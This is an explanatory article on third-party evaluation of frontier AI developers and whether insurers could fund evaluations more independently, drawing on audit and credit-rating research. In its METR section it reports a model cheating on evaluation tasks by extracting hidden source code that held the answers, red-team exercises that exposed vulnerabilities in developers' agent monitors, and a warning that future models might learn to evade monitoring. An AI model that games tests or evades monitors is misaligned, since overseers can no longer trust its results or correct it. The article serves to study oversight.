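# Insurers and the independent evaluation of frontier AI risk

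## What is third-party evaluation of frontier AI, and where could insurers come in?

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI is the assessment of a highly capable AI system, or of the company that trains it, by an organisation the company does not own. Frontier developers, which train systems at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own systems before release, and several also allow outside evaluations. Outside evaluators provide assurance, meaning they give governments, customers and the public some grounds to rely on a developer's claims about risk. The developer usually picks the evaluator and sometimes pays it.

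One proposed remedy for the weakness of that arrangement is to bring in insurers. An insurer that has promised to pay for the harm an AI system causes loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment, where a developer might settle for a flattering one. The strength of this incentive depends a good deal on the insurer's role.

### What outside evaluators examine

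Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, argued in a keynote that when companies write their own tests and grade themselves, the results can be biased and hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes the talk. Frontier Model Forum (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, describes a more modest role for outsiders, whose assessments would confirm or supplement two stages of internal work, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards hold.

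Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if nobody stopped it, such as break into computer networks or carry out AI research on its own. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to try to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400).

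METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Even the most laboratory-like part of an evaluation can therefore end in a judgment that relies on evidence from the company being evaluated.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access controls meant to prevent an AI system's capabilities from causing harm, and evaluators test them mostly by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

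Security and company practice have received less attention so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors cover the theft of models and user data, deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It also recommends that they examine the hardware and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the model, because a model used only inside the company can do damage too. The coauthors include staff of METR and of the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, so some of the people making this case would also supply the service.

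An *evaluation* measures something, as METR did with the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. An *audit* examines whether a developer's claims and practices meet stated criteria. Full audits of frontier developers hardly exist yet, but METR's review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report comes close. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (2026) checked the argument using non-public material and found the support inadequate. Anthropic's internal survey on how people used the model had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to settle much, and the write-up counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own evaluations, supported it.

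*Certification* turns a finding into a mark that people can rely on without reading the full report. According to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), Connecticut is preparing a pilot for AI in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court.

The choice of word matters because outsiders tend to assume a model has been audited whenever an evaluator has had any involvement with it. After METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that neither model should be regarded as audited. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

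### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Frontier developers do not pay all their evaluators. METR gets its funding from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it also takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use.

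Free tokens are worth money, so they can give an evaluator a conflict of interest. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time METR was still willing to take donations, within limits, from individual employees of the developers, which its current rule prohibits.

Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, by contrast generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy industry of evaluators needs proper pay. When the client is a developer, the company under test therefore pays for the test. To limit this conflict of interest, Apollo refuses work where its fee depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from organisations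 it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and is publicly funded. It tests models itself and also tries to improve the tests that others run. AISI (2026) reports that its international network has completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. Commercial testing firms earn their income from fees. Whether a firm depends on the developer varies by contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

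Donations may not be enough to fund evaluation across the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which would break the financial tie between any one company and its evaluator. METR looks like an exception, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But one well-funded nonprofit can't examine every model, and its donors may not keep giving.

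Developers have much more control over who evaluates their models than over who pays for the evaluation. METR lists fifteen reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them produced in partnership with the developer. It wrote the other three without any company involvement, and all three concern models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For a closed model, a serious evaluation before release requires the developer's consent, so even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer can lose its access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can use this position to influence the timing and scope of assessments that draw on non-public information, and whether they are published.

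To show the risk of letting the assessed party both choose and pay its assessor, Weil usually cites the credit-rating agencies, which issuers of securities could play off against each other before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Insurance, by way of a tree surgeon

An example of a small policy can explain the few insurance terms the argument uses. Suppose a firm of two tree surgeons buys liability insurance, which pays for harm the firm does to others, such as dropping a branch through somebody's roof. The figures in this example are invented.

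The firm pays the insurer a *premium* of $6,000 a year. The insurer will pay no more than $1 million under the policy, which is the *policy limit*. The firm pays the first $5,000 of any claim, which is the *deductible*. A policy may also contain *exclusions*, clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. For example, a policy might exclude losses from work near power lines.

*Underwriting* is the insurer's decision whether to take the risk, at what price and on what conditions. Suppose a firm like this causes, on average, one $50,000 accident every ten years. After the deductible, the insurer pays $45,000 per accident, or an average of $4,500 a year, which leaves $1,500 of the premium for expenses and profit. The insurer might also cover the firm only if its ropes are inspected every year.

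An insurer with a thousand such policies can absorb the cost of one bad accident. A hurricane is harder to absorb because it sends all thousand firms up damaged trees in the same week, so the claims arrive together. Insurers buy *reinsurance* to protect against this, which means they pay a second insurer to take on part of their losses, often those above an agreed amount.

Once the firm has its policy, it may put off replacing a worn rope, since the insurer would pay for most of the damage. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care *moral hazard*. Insurers can counter it with the deductible, which leaves the firm with something to lose, and with the rope inspection.

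*Adverse selection* arises earlier, when firms decide whether to buy. Suppose half the firms are careful and cost the insurer $2,000 a year each, while the careless half cost $7,000 each. The average is the $4,500 above. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $6,000, and some careful firms decide this is too much for the risk they pose and go without. If all of them leave, only the $7,000 firms remain, and the insurer loses $1,000 on every policy before paying its own staff. If it raises the price, it drives out the better of the remaining firms. A reliable inspection would let it charge careful firms $3,500 and careless ones $8,500, with the same margin on each. This is the basic commercial reason for an insurer to care about assessments.

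The last term matters most for AI. Suppose the tree falls on a gas main and does $3 million of damage. The insurer pays its $1 million, the firm's van, tools and savings cover another $200,000, and the remaining $1.8 million goes unpaid. The firm is *judgment-proof* for that amount: a court can award the money but nobody can collect it, so the threat of having to pay it doesn't deter the firm. Weil argues that frontier developers are in this position on a larger scale, because the worst harms their systems might cause far exceed what the companies would sell for. He says this also gives them little reason to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, since they would be paying to insure a debt they could never have settled anyway.

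Cover for AI does exist on a smaller scale. ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* describes policies for losses from causes such as a chatbot's bad advice, and quotes an analyst who finds AI exclusions in many ordinary business policies.

### Four jobs for an insurer

In the tree surgeon example, the insurer could send its own inspector before quoting a price. Weil has a similar arrangement in mind for frontier AI. Before covering a developer, an insurer would hire specialists or contract an independent firm to evaluate it, so the evaluator would answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The developer would still have to give the evaluator access, but would no longer choose or pay them.

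A cheaper option is for insurers of AI developers to accept the evaluations that developers already arrange. Weil expects the existing evaluators to supply much of what insurers need to set a premium. But the evaluator's client is still the developer, even though the insurer's money is at stake, so the original conflict of interest returns. The insurer's main protection is that it can refuse a report it does not trust, or charge a higher premium to cover the uncertainty. That only helps if it has people who can tell a rigorous evaluation from a lenient one.

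Evaluations can go out of date quickly, which complicates both of these jobs. Commercial liability policies usually last a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding on an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Weil proposes that insurers reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, and handle ordinary updates through continued monitoring. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires ongoing access to the developer, which is much harder to arrange than a single review before signing.

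Insurers could also jointly fund a laboratory, which could test each product once for all of them. Weil's models are Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate vehicles. Such a laboratory does not depend on any single developer or insurer. But its tests concern products and methods in general, so an insurer would still need to find out how a particular company behaves.

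An insurer's fourth possible job is to cover the *evaluator*, as insurers already cover accountants and surveyors, and pay when someone who relied on a negligent report wins damages. This would give the insurer a reason to check evaluators' methods and stop covering careless ones. But its stake would be narrower than that of the developer's insurer. If a careful evaluator misses a danger that nobody knew how to test for, it may owe nothing, and then its insurer owes nothing either, however large the harm.

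### Three links of candour

For a candid assessment of a frontier AI developer to be useful, the developer has to show the evaluator any problems, the evaluator has to report them to whoever is paying, and the payer has to tell the public. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other two work.

The first link is currently weak. Brundage and colleagues grade assessments on four levels of assurance, according to how much the assessor has to take on the company's word. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. In METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, and METR took the disclosure as a good sign. But METR also warned that a later model with a cleaner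 record might have learned to evade the monitoring, and that a traditional evaluation before release could not determine whether it had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Evaluators also distrust developers. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's own interface, the developer can read the test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from the testers. The pilot reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the arrangement still relied partly on trusting Google.

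The second link breaks when an evaluator softens its findings to keep a client. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result. This guards against direct payment for a favorable finding, but less against the hope of being hired again, which is the pressure that worries Weil. METR, which Anthropic does not pay, wrote a blunt review of Anthropic's risk report. That is consistent with Weil's worry, though one case can't show that METR was blunt because it wasn't paid.

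METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had not paid for the work. Its power over publication came from the contract that gave METR access.

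Some of this secrecy makes the first link possible. Developers share sensitive material with METR because METR keeps it confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. If publication rules were looser, developers might well share less, leaving evaluators with less to publish.

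If insurers rather than developers paid for evaluations, the second link would be affected most directly, because the evaluator would then have a client who wants to hear bad news. The effect on the first link is harder to predict, since a developer that volunteers a problem may face a higher premium. On the third link, an insurer that has paid for a report has no obvious reason to share it with the public, or with competitors who could use it to price the same risk. Weil accepts this and proposes that the law require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

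## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

A client that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient assessment without asking for one, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI model's true risk score is 50, and three honest evaluators each estimate it with a random error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 (these figures are made up). Each evaluator is right on average. But if the developer can sound out all three and hire the one with the lowest score, the score it publishes will average about 41.5. With five evaluators, it will average about 38.

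The evaluators would probably soon change too. Those who tend to report high scores get less work, so they leave the business or start to notice which reports lead to new contracts. A developer that simply hires whoever it finds easiest to work with will have the same effect.

*Selection* of this kind has an effect even when no fee could sway the evaluators. *Payment* is a separate influence, because an evaluator who depends on the client's money has a reason to keep the client happy even if the client has nobody else to hire. The size of the fee matters too, since an evaluator may skip measurements that the fee doesn't cover. *Repeat business* adds to the pressure because this year's report can affect next year's contract. All of this depends on the *chance of being checked*. If nobody compares the report with the facts, the evaluator has very little to lose by being lenient.

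These influences usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one causes the harm, but they can occur separately. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it needs their consent to test the next closed model, so it still faces something like the pressure of repeat business.

Vehicle emissions tests give some idea of how letting customers choose their evaluator affects results when who pays stays the same. Drivers everywhere pay the garage that tests their car, but some garages have more competitors nearby than others. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. This comparison is observational, and places with many garages may differ from places with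 few in other ways. Still, losing those customers is what one would expect if drivers were looking for garages that would pass their cars.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these arrangements comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, certain factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to both the factory and the state regulator.

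The regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had decent safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Plants that gave a figure paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

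The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Technical staff from engineering colleges then carried out *backchecks* on a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where one would happen.

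In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, so they could average different pollutants into one score. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

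Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at some plants in the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of the plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, where a plant passes without standing out, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

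The reforms reduced these false passes by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but some false reporting remained. For particulates, auditors in the reformed system placed 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at other plants, so the reform did more than attract a more honest type of auditor. Many auditors in Gujarat could apparently be impartial when the terms of the job changed, although the psychologist Max Bazerman and his coauthors had earlier suggested that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

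About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, although the researchers give reasons to think the high readings were genuine. Honest audits seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was ready to act on the results.

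The experiment's main limitation on the question of who should pay is that it tested the reforms as a package. The sample was too small to test random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay separately, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of replacing payment by the plant with central payment.

The evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and backchecks, is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At plants in the old system, auditors who had recently seen a client backchecked reported more accurately, although the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this second result tentative, but it suggests that backchecks can improve reporting somewhat even if nothing else changes.

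They also doubt that most of the parts would have worked well alone. An auditor with higher pay and no backchecks could pocket the extra money. Backchecks would be a weak incentive if plants still picked their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A central pool without random assignment would let plants shop around for auditors. This is a problem for any proposal that changes only who pays. If an insurer hires the evaluator, the developer no longer selects or pays it, but someone still has to do the backchecks. In Gujarat, a group of colleges did them. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they never audited the plants in the experiment themselves.

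### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

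Moody's ratings are the benchmark, so a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as though one bond in five had moved up one category. The increase lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974. In the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) add that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

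*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and argues that the higher ratings, which look like a fairly clear case of payment buying leniency, were better informed. A company that has a contract with a rating agency may show it information that outsiders can't see. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher later profits, and after the switch these agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid agencies.

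The two findings can both be true. An agency could learn more from its clients and also favour them. Its ratings would then distinguish good bonds from bad ones better than before, but still be a little too high overall. This possibility matters a lot for AI because evaluators depend on what developers are willing to show them. If an evaluator gets access by being the developer's contractor, ending that relationship could make the evaluator more impartial but less well informed.

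The evidence on repeat business is harder to explain by the agency having better information. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. If the agency had learned that these firms were sounder than they looked, they should have defaulted less. The ratings advantage was also larger for firms with more incentive to manipulate what they told the agency or to press it for a higher grade. Investors seem to have partly allowed for this advantage, because they paid less for the bonds of long-standing clients.

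*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) examines how a second opinion affects an agency's ratings. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay, began covering different companies at different times. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes were more informative. The CFA Institute's (2014) digest of the study adds that the market also reacted more to those rating changes.

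Issuers still paid S&P throughout, but anyone could now compare its ratings with those of Egan-Jones, which had no issuer to please. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, although Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random and may have begun covering those whose S&P ratings were about to become more responsive for other reasons.

The second opinion may have affected the companies too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* uses the same staggered arrival of Egan-Jones and finds that managers then volunteered more bad news. The effect was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and where managers had more reason to withhold information. Managers may have disclosed more because hiding bad news is less useful when someone else is likely to report it.

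However, *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model led to stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Because Egan-Jones was the only investor-paid agency in the comparison, the effect of the payment model is difficult to separate from the quality of one small firm. The comparison also understates what Egan-Jones contributes if, as Xia's result suggests, S&P's ratings improved because Egan-Jones was watching it.

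Changing who pays can also introduce a new bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yield bond has an inflated rating. On this account, the agency was giving its paying customers what they wanted, as issuer-paid agencies allegedly do. Fazeli's paper is a draft, but the mechanism is plausible, so the claim that a particular payer, such as an insurer, wants accuracy needs its own argument.

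### Does reputation keep paid auditors honest?

The usual defence of letting clients pay is that an auditor has a reputation to protect. A favourable report is valuable only if other people believe it, so an auditor known for selling favourable reports will soon have no clients. That would hurt the auditor more than losing one client who was annoyed by a bad report.

Defenders of the credit-rating agencies say that their results were better than critics allow. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that the issuer-pays model produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the potential conflict of interest. It reports that even for the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly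 the right order, but it is a weak test of leniency, because an agency could rate every security too highly and still get the order right. A buyer who trusts a top rating cares about how often top-rated securities default.

A companion paper on Gujarat, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), examines reputation more directly. It uses the backchecks to grade 17 auditors whom plants had hired themselves under the old system. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution than the backchecks found, although the gap was statistically clear for only seven. The auditors ranged from unbiased to understating pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

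More accurate auditors seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned an estimated 2,833 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, or 12% of the average fee, but with only 17 auditors, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The link between accuracy and penalties is firmer. The same increase in accuracy was associated with 22% fewer costly penalties from the regulator, such as closure orders, and this difference did not shrink after accounting for the pollution the regulator had previously seen at each plant.

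Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors as a signal. The head of the regulator said that his agency knew the good auditors from the bad ones, so a report from a good one could persuade it to leave a plant alone. Reputation therefore supported some good auditors even in a market this bad, but poor ones outnumbered them. It gave dirty plants no reason to leave their lenient auditors, so the plants that most needed an honest audit were the least likely to buy one.

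Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, where a few large firms each have a valuable name, but they note that recent American history suggests concentration isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight. They also point to work by Griffin and Tang on a single credit-rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team, which didn't set the ratings, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

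Legal liability, like reputation, should discourage careless auditing, since an auditor who signs a careless report may have to compensate whoever relied on it. The Gujarat experiment did not test lawsuits, but the regulator there could revoke an auditor's certificate for false reports, and under the old system nearly three in ten readings were false anyway. The regulator thought the audits so unreliable that its review of them was mostly a formality. Lawsuits would face a similar difficulty, because no one can sue over a bad report until someone discovers that it was bad, and when the risk is a rare catastrophe, that discovery may come only after the catastrophe has happened.

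Weil grants that AI verifiers would have some incentive to be rigorous, since they could lose their certification and reputation, but he expects the pressure from developers to be stronger. He also doubts that customers would add enough pressure for rigor, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought the product. In Gujarat, accurate auditors found a niche because the regulator read the reports, could tell the auditors apart, and had some power over the plants. An AI evaluator's reputation would likewise need readers who can tell evaluators apart and have some power over developers.

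### How far the analogy reaches

The case that AI evaluators go easy on developers rests on analogy with these other industries and on reasoning about incentives. Brundage and colleagues think that evaluators' need for access to future models may put implicit pressure on them to avoid unwelcome findings, but they don't measure how much difference it makes. Their description is more credible because some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, so they are describing a pressure on their own employers. Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence on alternative ways to pay evaluators to recommend any one of them, but that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

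The four influences apply to AI to different degrees. Shopping around for an evaluator is probably harder for a frontier developer than it was for a textile plant. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and the organisations tend to specialise in one kind of risk. A developer that wants a softer test for deception may not find another evaluator with the same standing. But it can narrow the test's scope or skip the test, whereas the Gujarat plants risked closure if they submitted no audit.

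Who pays matters less for evaluators that refuse developers' money than for those that charge fees. The pressure to win repeat business probably carries over best to AI evaluation, because evaluators want access to a developer's next model whether or not the developer pays them. If so, paying evaluators from another source would leave much of the problem in place unless it also gave them a secure right of access.

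AI compares worst with Gujarat on the chance that an evaluator's work will be checked. The engineering colleges could take the same sample from the same pipe ten days later and get a number that everyone accepted as the truth. Frontier models often have no such number. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied enormously depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR published all of them, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have reported only the figure that suited its client, and a second team repeating the test might not have been able to show that it was wrong.

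A proper test of bias among AI evaluators would resemble the Gujarat experiment. Two teams would evaluate the same model with the same access, one chosen by the developer and the other drawn at random from a qualified pool, and neither would see the other's findings before submitting its own. With enough pairs, a consistent gap between the findings of the chosen teams and the random ones would measure the effect of letting developers choose. But Gujarat had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them, so it could take years to collect enough pairs, and the developers would have to agree to the test.

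## Why would an insurer want an accurate assessment?

An insurer makes money on a policy when the premium is more than the claims it pays and the cost of running the policy. On average:

*Expected profit = premium − expected claims up to the policy limit − cost of assessment and administration*

Expected claims are the average amount the insurer would pay out if the same year were repeated many times. The insurer chooses the premium and knows roughly what its staff cost, but it has to estimate the expected claims. If that estimate is wrong, the premium will be too.

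An insurer loses money whether it overestimates or underestimates a risk. As Weil puts it, insurers pay for underpricing in claims and lose the client if they overprice. An evaluator hired by the developer, by contrast, mainly has reason to avoid being too harsh.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluations could help set premiums for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little human oversight. Performance tests show how often a system fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system, shows how badly it can fail. The paper's formula multiplies the chance of a failure by its likely cost and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers have losses at once, and adds a profit margin. When a technology changes quickly,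 tests have an advantage over claims records because they measure the current system. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers adopted this approach.

### Two developers that look alike

As a made-up example, suppose two frontier developers with similar revenue and models each apply for a policy with a $200 million limit. One has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that uses up the whole limit, and the other has a 5% chance. Neither causes smaller losses. Expected claims are $2 million a year for the safer developer and $10 million for the riskier one.

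An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each the average, $6 million. If both buy, it breaks even before its own costs. But the safer developer is paying three times its expected claims, so it may go without insurance or look for an insurer that can recognize its lower risk. If it leaves, the first insurer collects $6 million from the riskier developer and pays out $10 million on average, losing $4 million a year. This is the same adverse selection the tree surgeons' insurer faced.

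Now suppose an evaluation costs $500,000 per developer and reliably shows which developer is riskier. The insurer can charge each developer its expected claims plus $1.5 million, which comes to $3.5 million for the safer one and $11.5 million for the riskier one. After paying for claims and the evaluation, the insurer expects to have $1 million left from each developer to cover administration and profit.

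| What the insurer does | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Insurer's average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges both $6 million, and both buy | +$4 million | −$4 million | $0 |
| Charges both $6 million, and the safer one leaves | no policy | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Charges both $11.5 million, and the safer one leaves | no policy | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Evaluates both, charges $3.5 million and $11.5 million | +$1 million | +$1 million | +$2 million |

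The insurer could avoid the $4 million loss without any evaluation by charging everyone $11.5 million. It would still be $500,000 better off with the evaluations, because they let it keep a good customer.

The evaluations have to be accurate, though. If an evaluation wrongly passes the riskier developer as safe, the insurer charges $3.5 million for a risk that costs it $10 million a year. Including the evaluation fee, it loses $7 million on that developer instead of making $1 million. If this happens more than one time in sixteen, the insurer would do better to skip the evaluations and charge everyone the high price. The opposite mistake is much cheaper. If the evaluation wrongly fails the safer developer, that developer leaves and the insurer is $1.5 million worse off.

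So an insurer in this position has a strong reason to want an accurate evaluation, though it will prefer errors that overstate risk to errors that understate it. One would expect the opposite bias when the developer pays. Competition would limit the insurer's bias somewhat, since a rival with a better evaluation could attract the safe developers that the first insurer had overcharged.

Insurers can also try to sort customers without an evaluation. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* draws on a 1976 model by the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which an insurer offers a choice between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. High-risk firms choose full cover because they are more likely to need it, and low-risk firms choose partial cover. But low-risk firms then end up with less insurance than they want. The safer developer, for example, might have a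 limit of $20 million instead of $200 million. Cyber insurers require detailed risk assessments to avoid this problem.

An insurer could also offer a lower price to customers who volunteer for an evaluation. The riskier developer would then have little reason to volunteer, and the insurer would save the cost of evaluating it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who could accept monitoring by their insurer in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30% safer.

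Developers that look alike can differ in risk. Trout and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar ability and age, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. But copyright is one of the easier risks to test. The example assumes that an evaluation can tell a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million loss from a 5% chance, which probably no current evaluation can do.

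An insurer's money is at stake for as long as the policy runs, so it still has an interest in the risk after the customer signs. Suppose it finds a fix that lowers the riskier developer's yearly chance of a loss from 5% to 4%. The insurer then saves $2 million a year in expected claims and keeps the whole premium until the policy comes up for renewal.

### What happens above the policy limit

Suppose one of these developers could also cause $20 billion of harm. The insurer would pay $200 million of it, the same as it would for a $200 million harm. The developer would pay the other $19.8 billion until its money ran out, and the victims would bear the rest.

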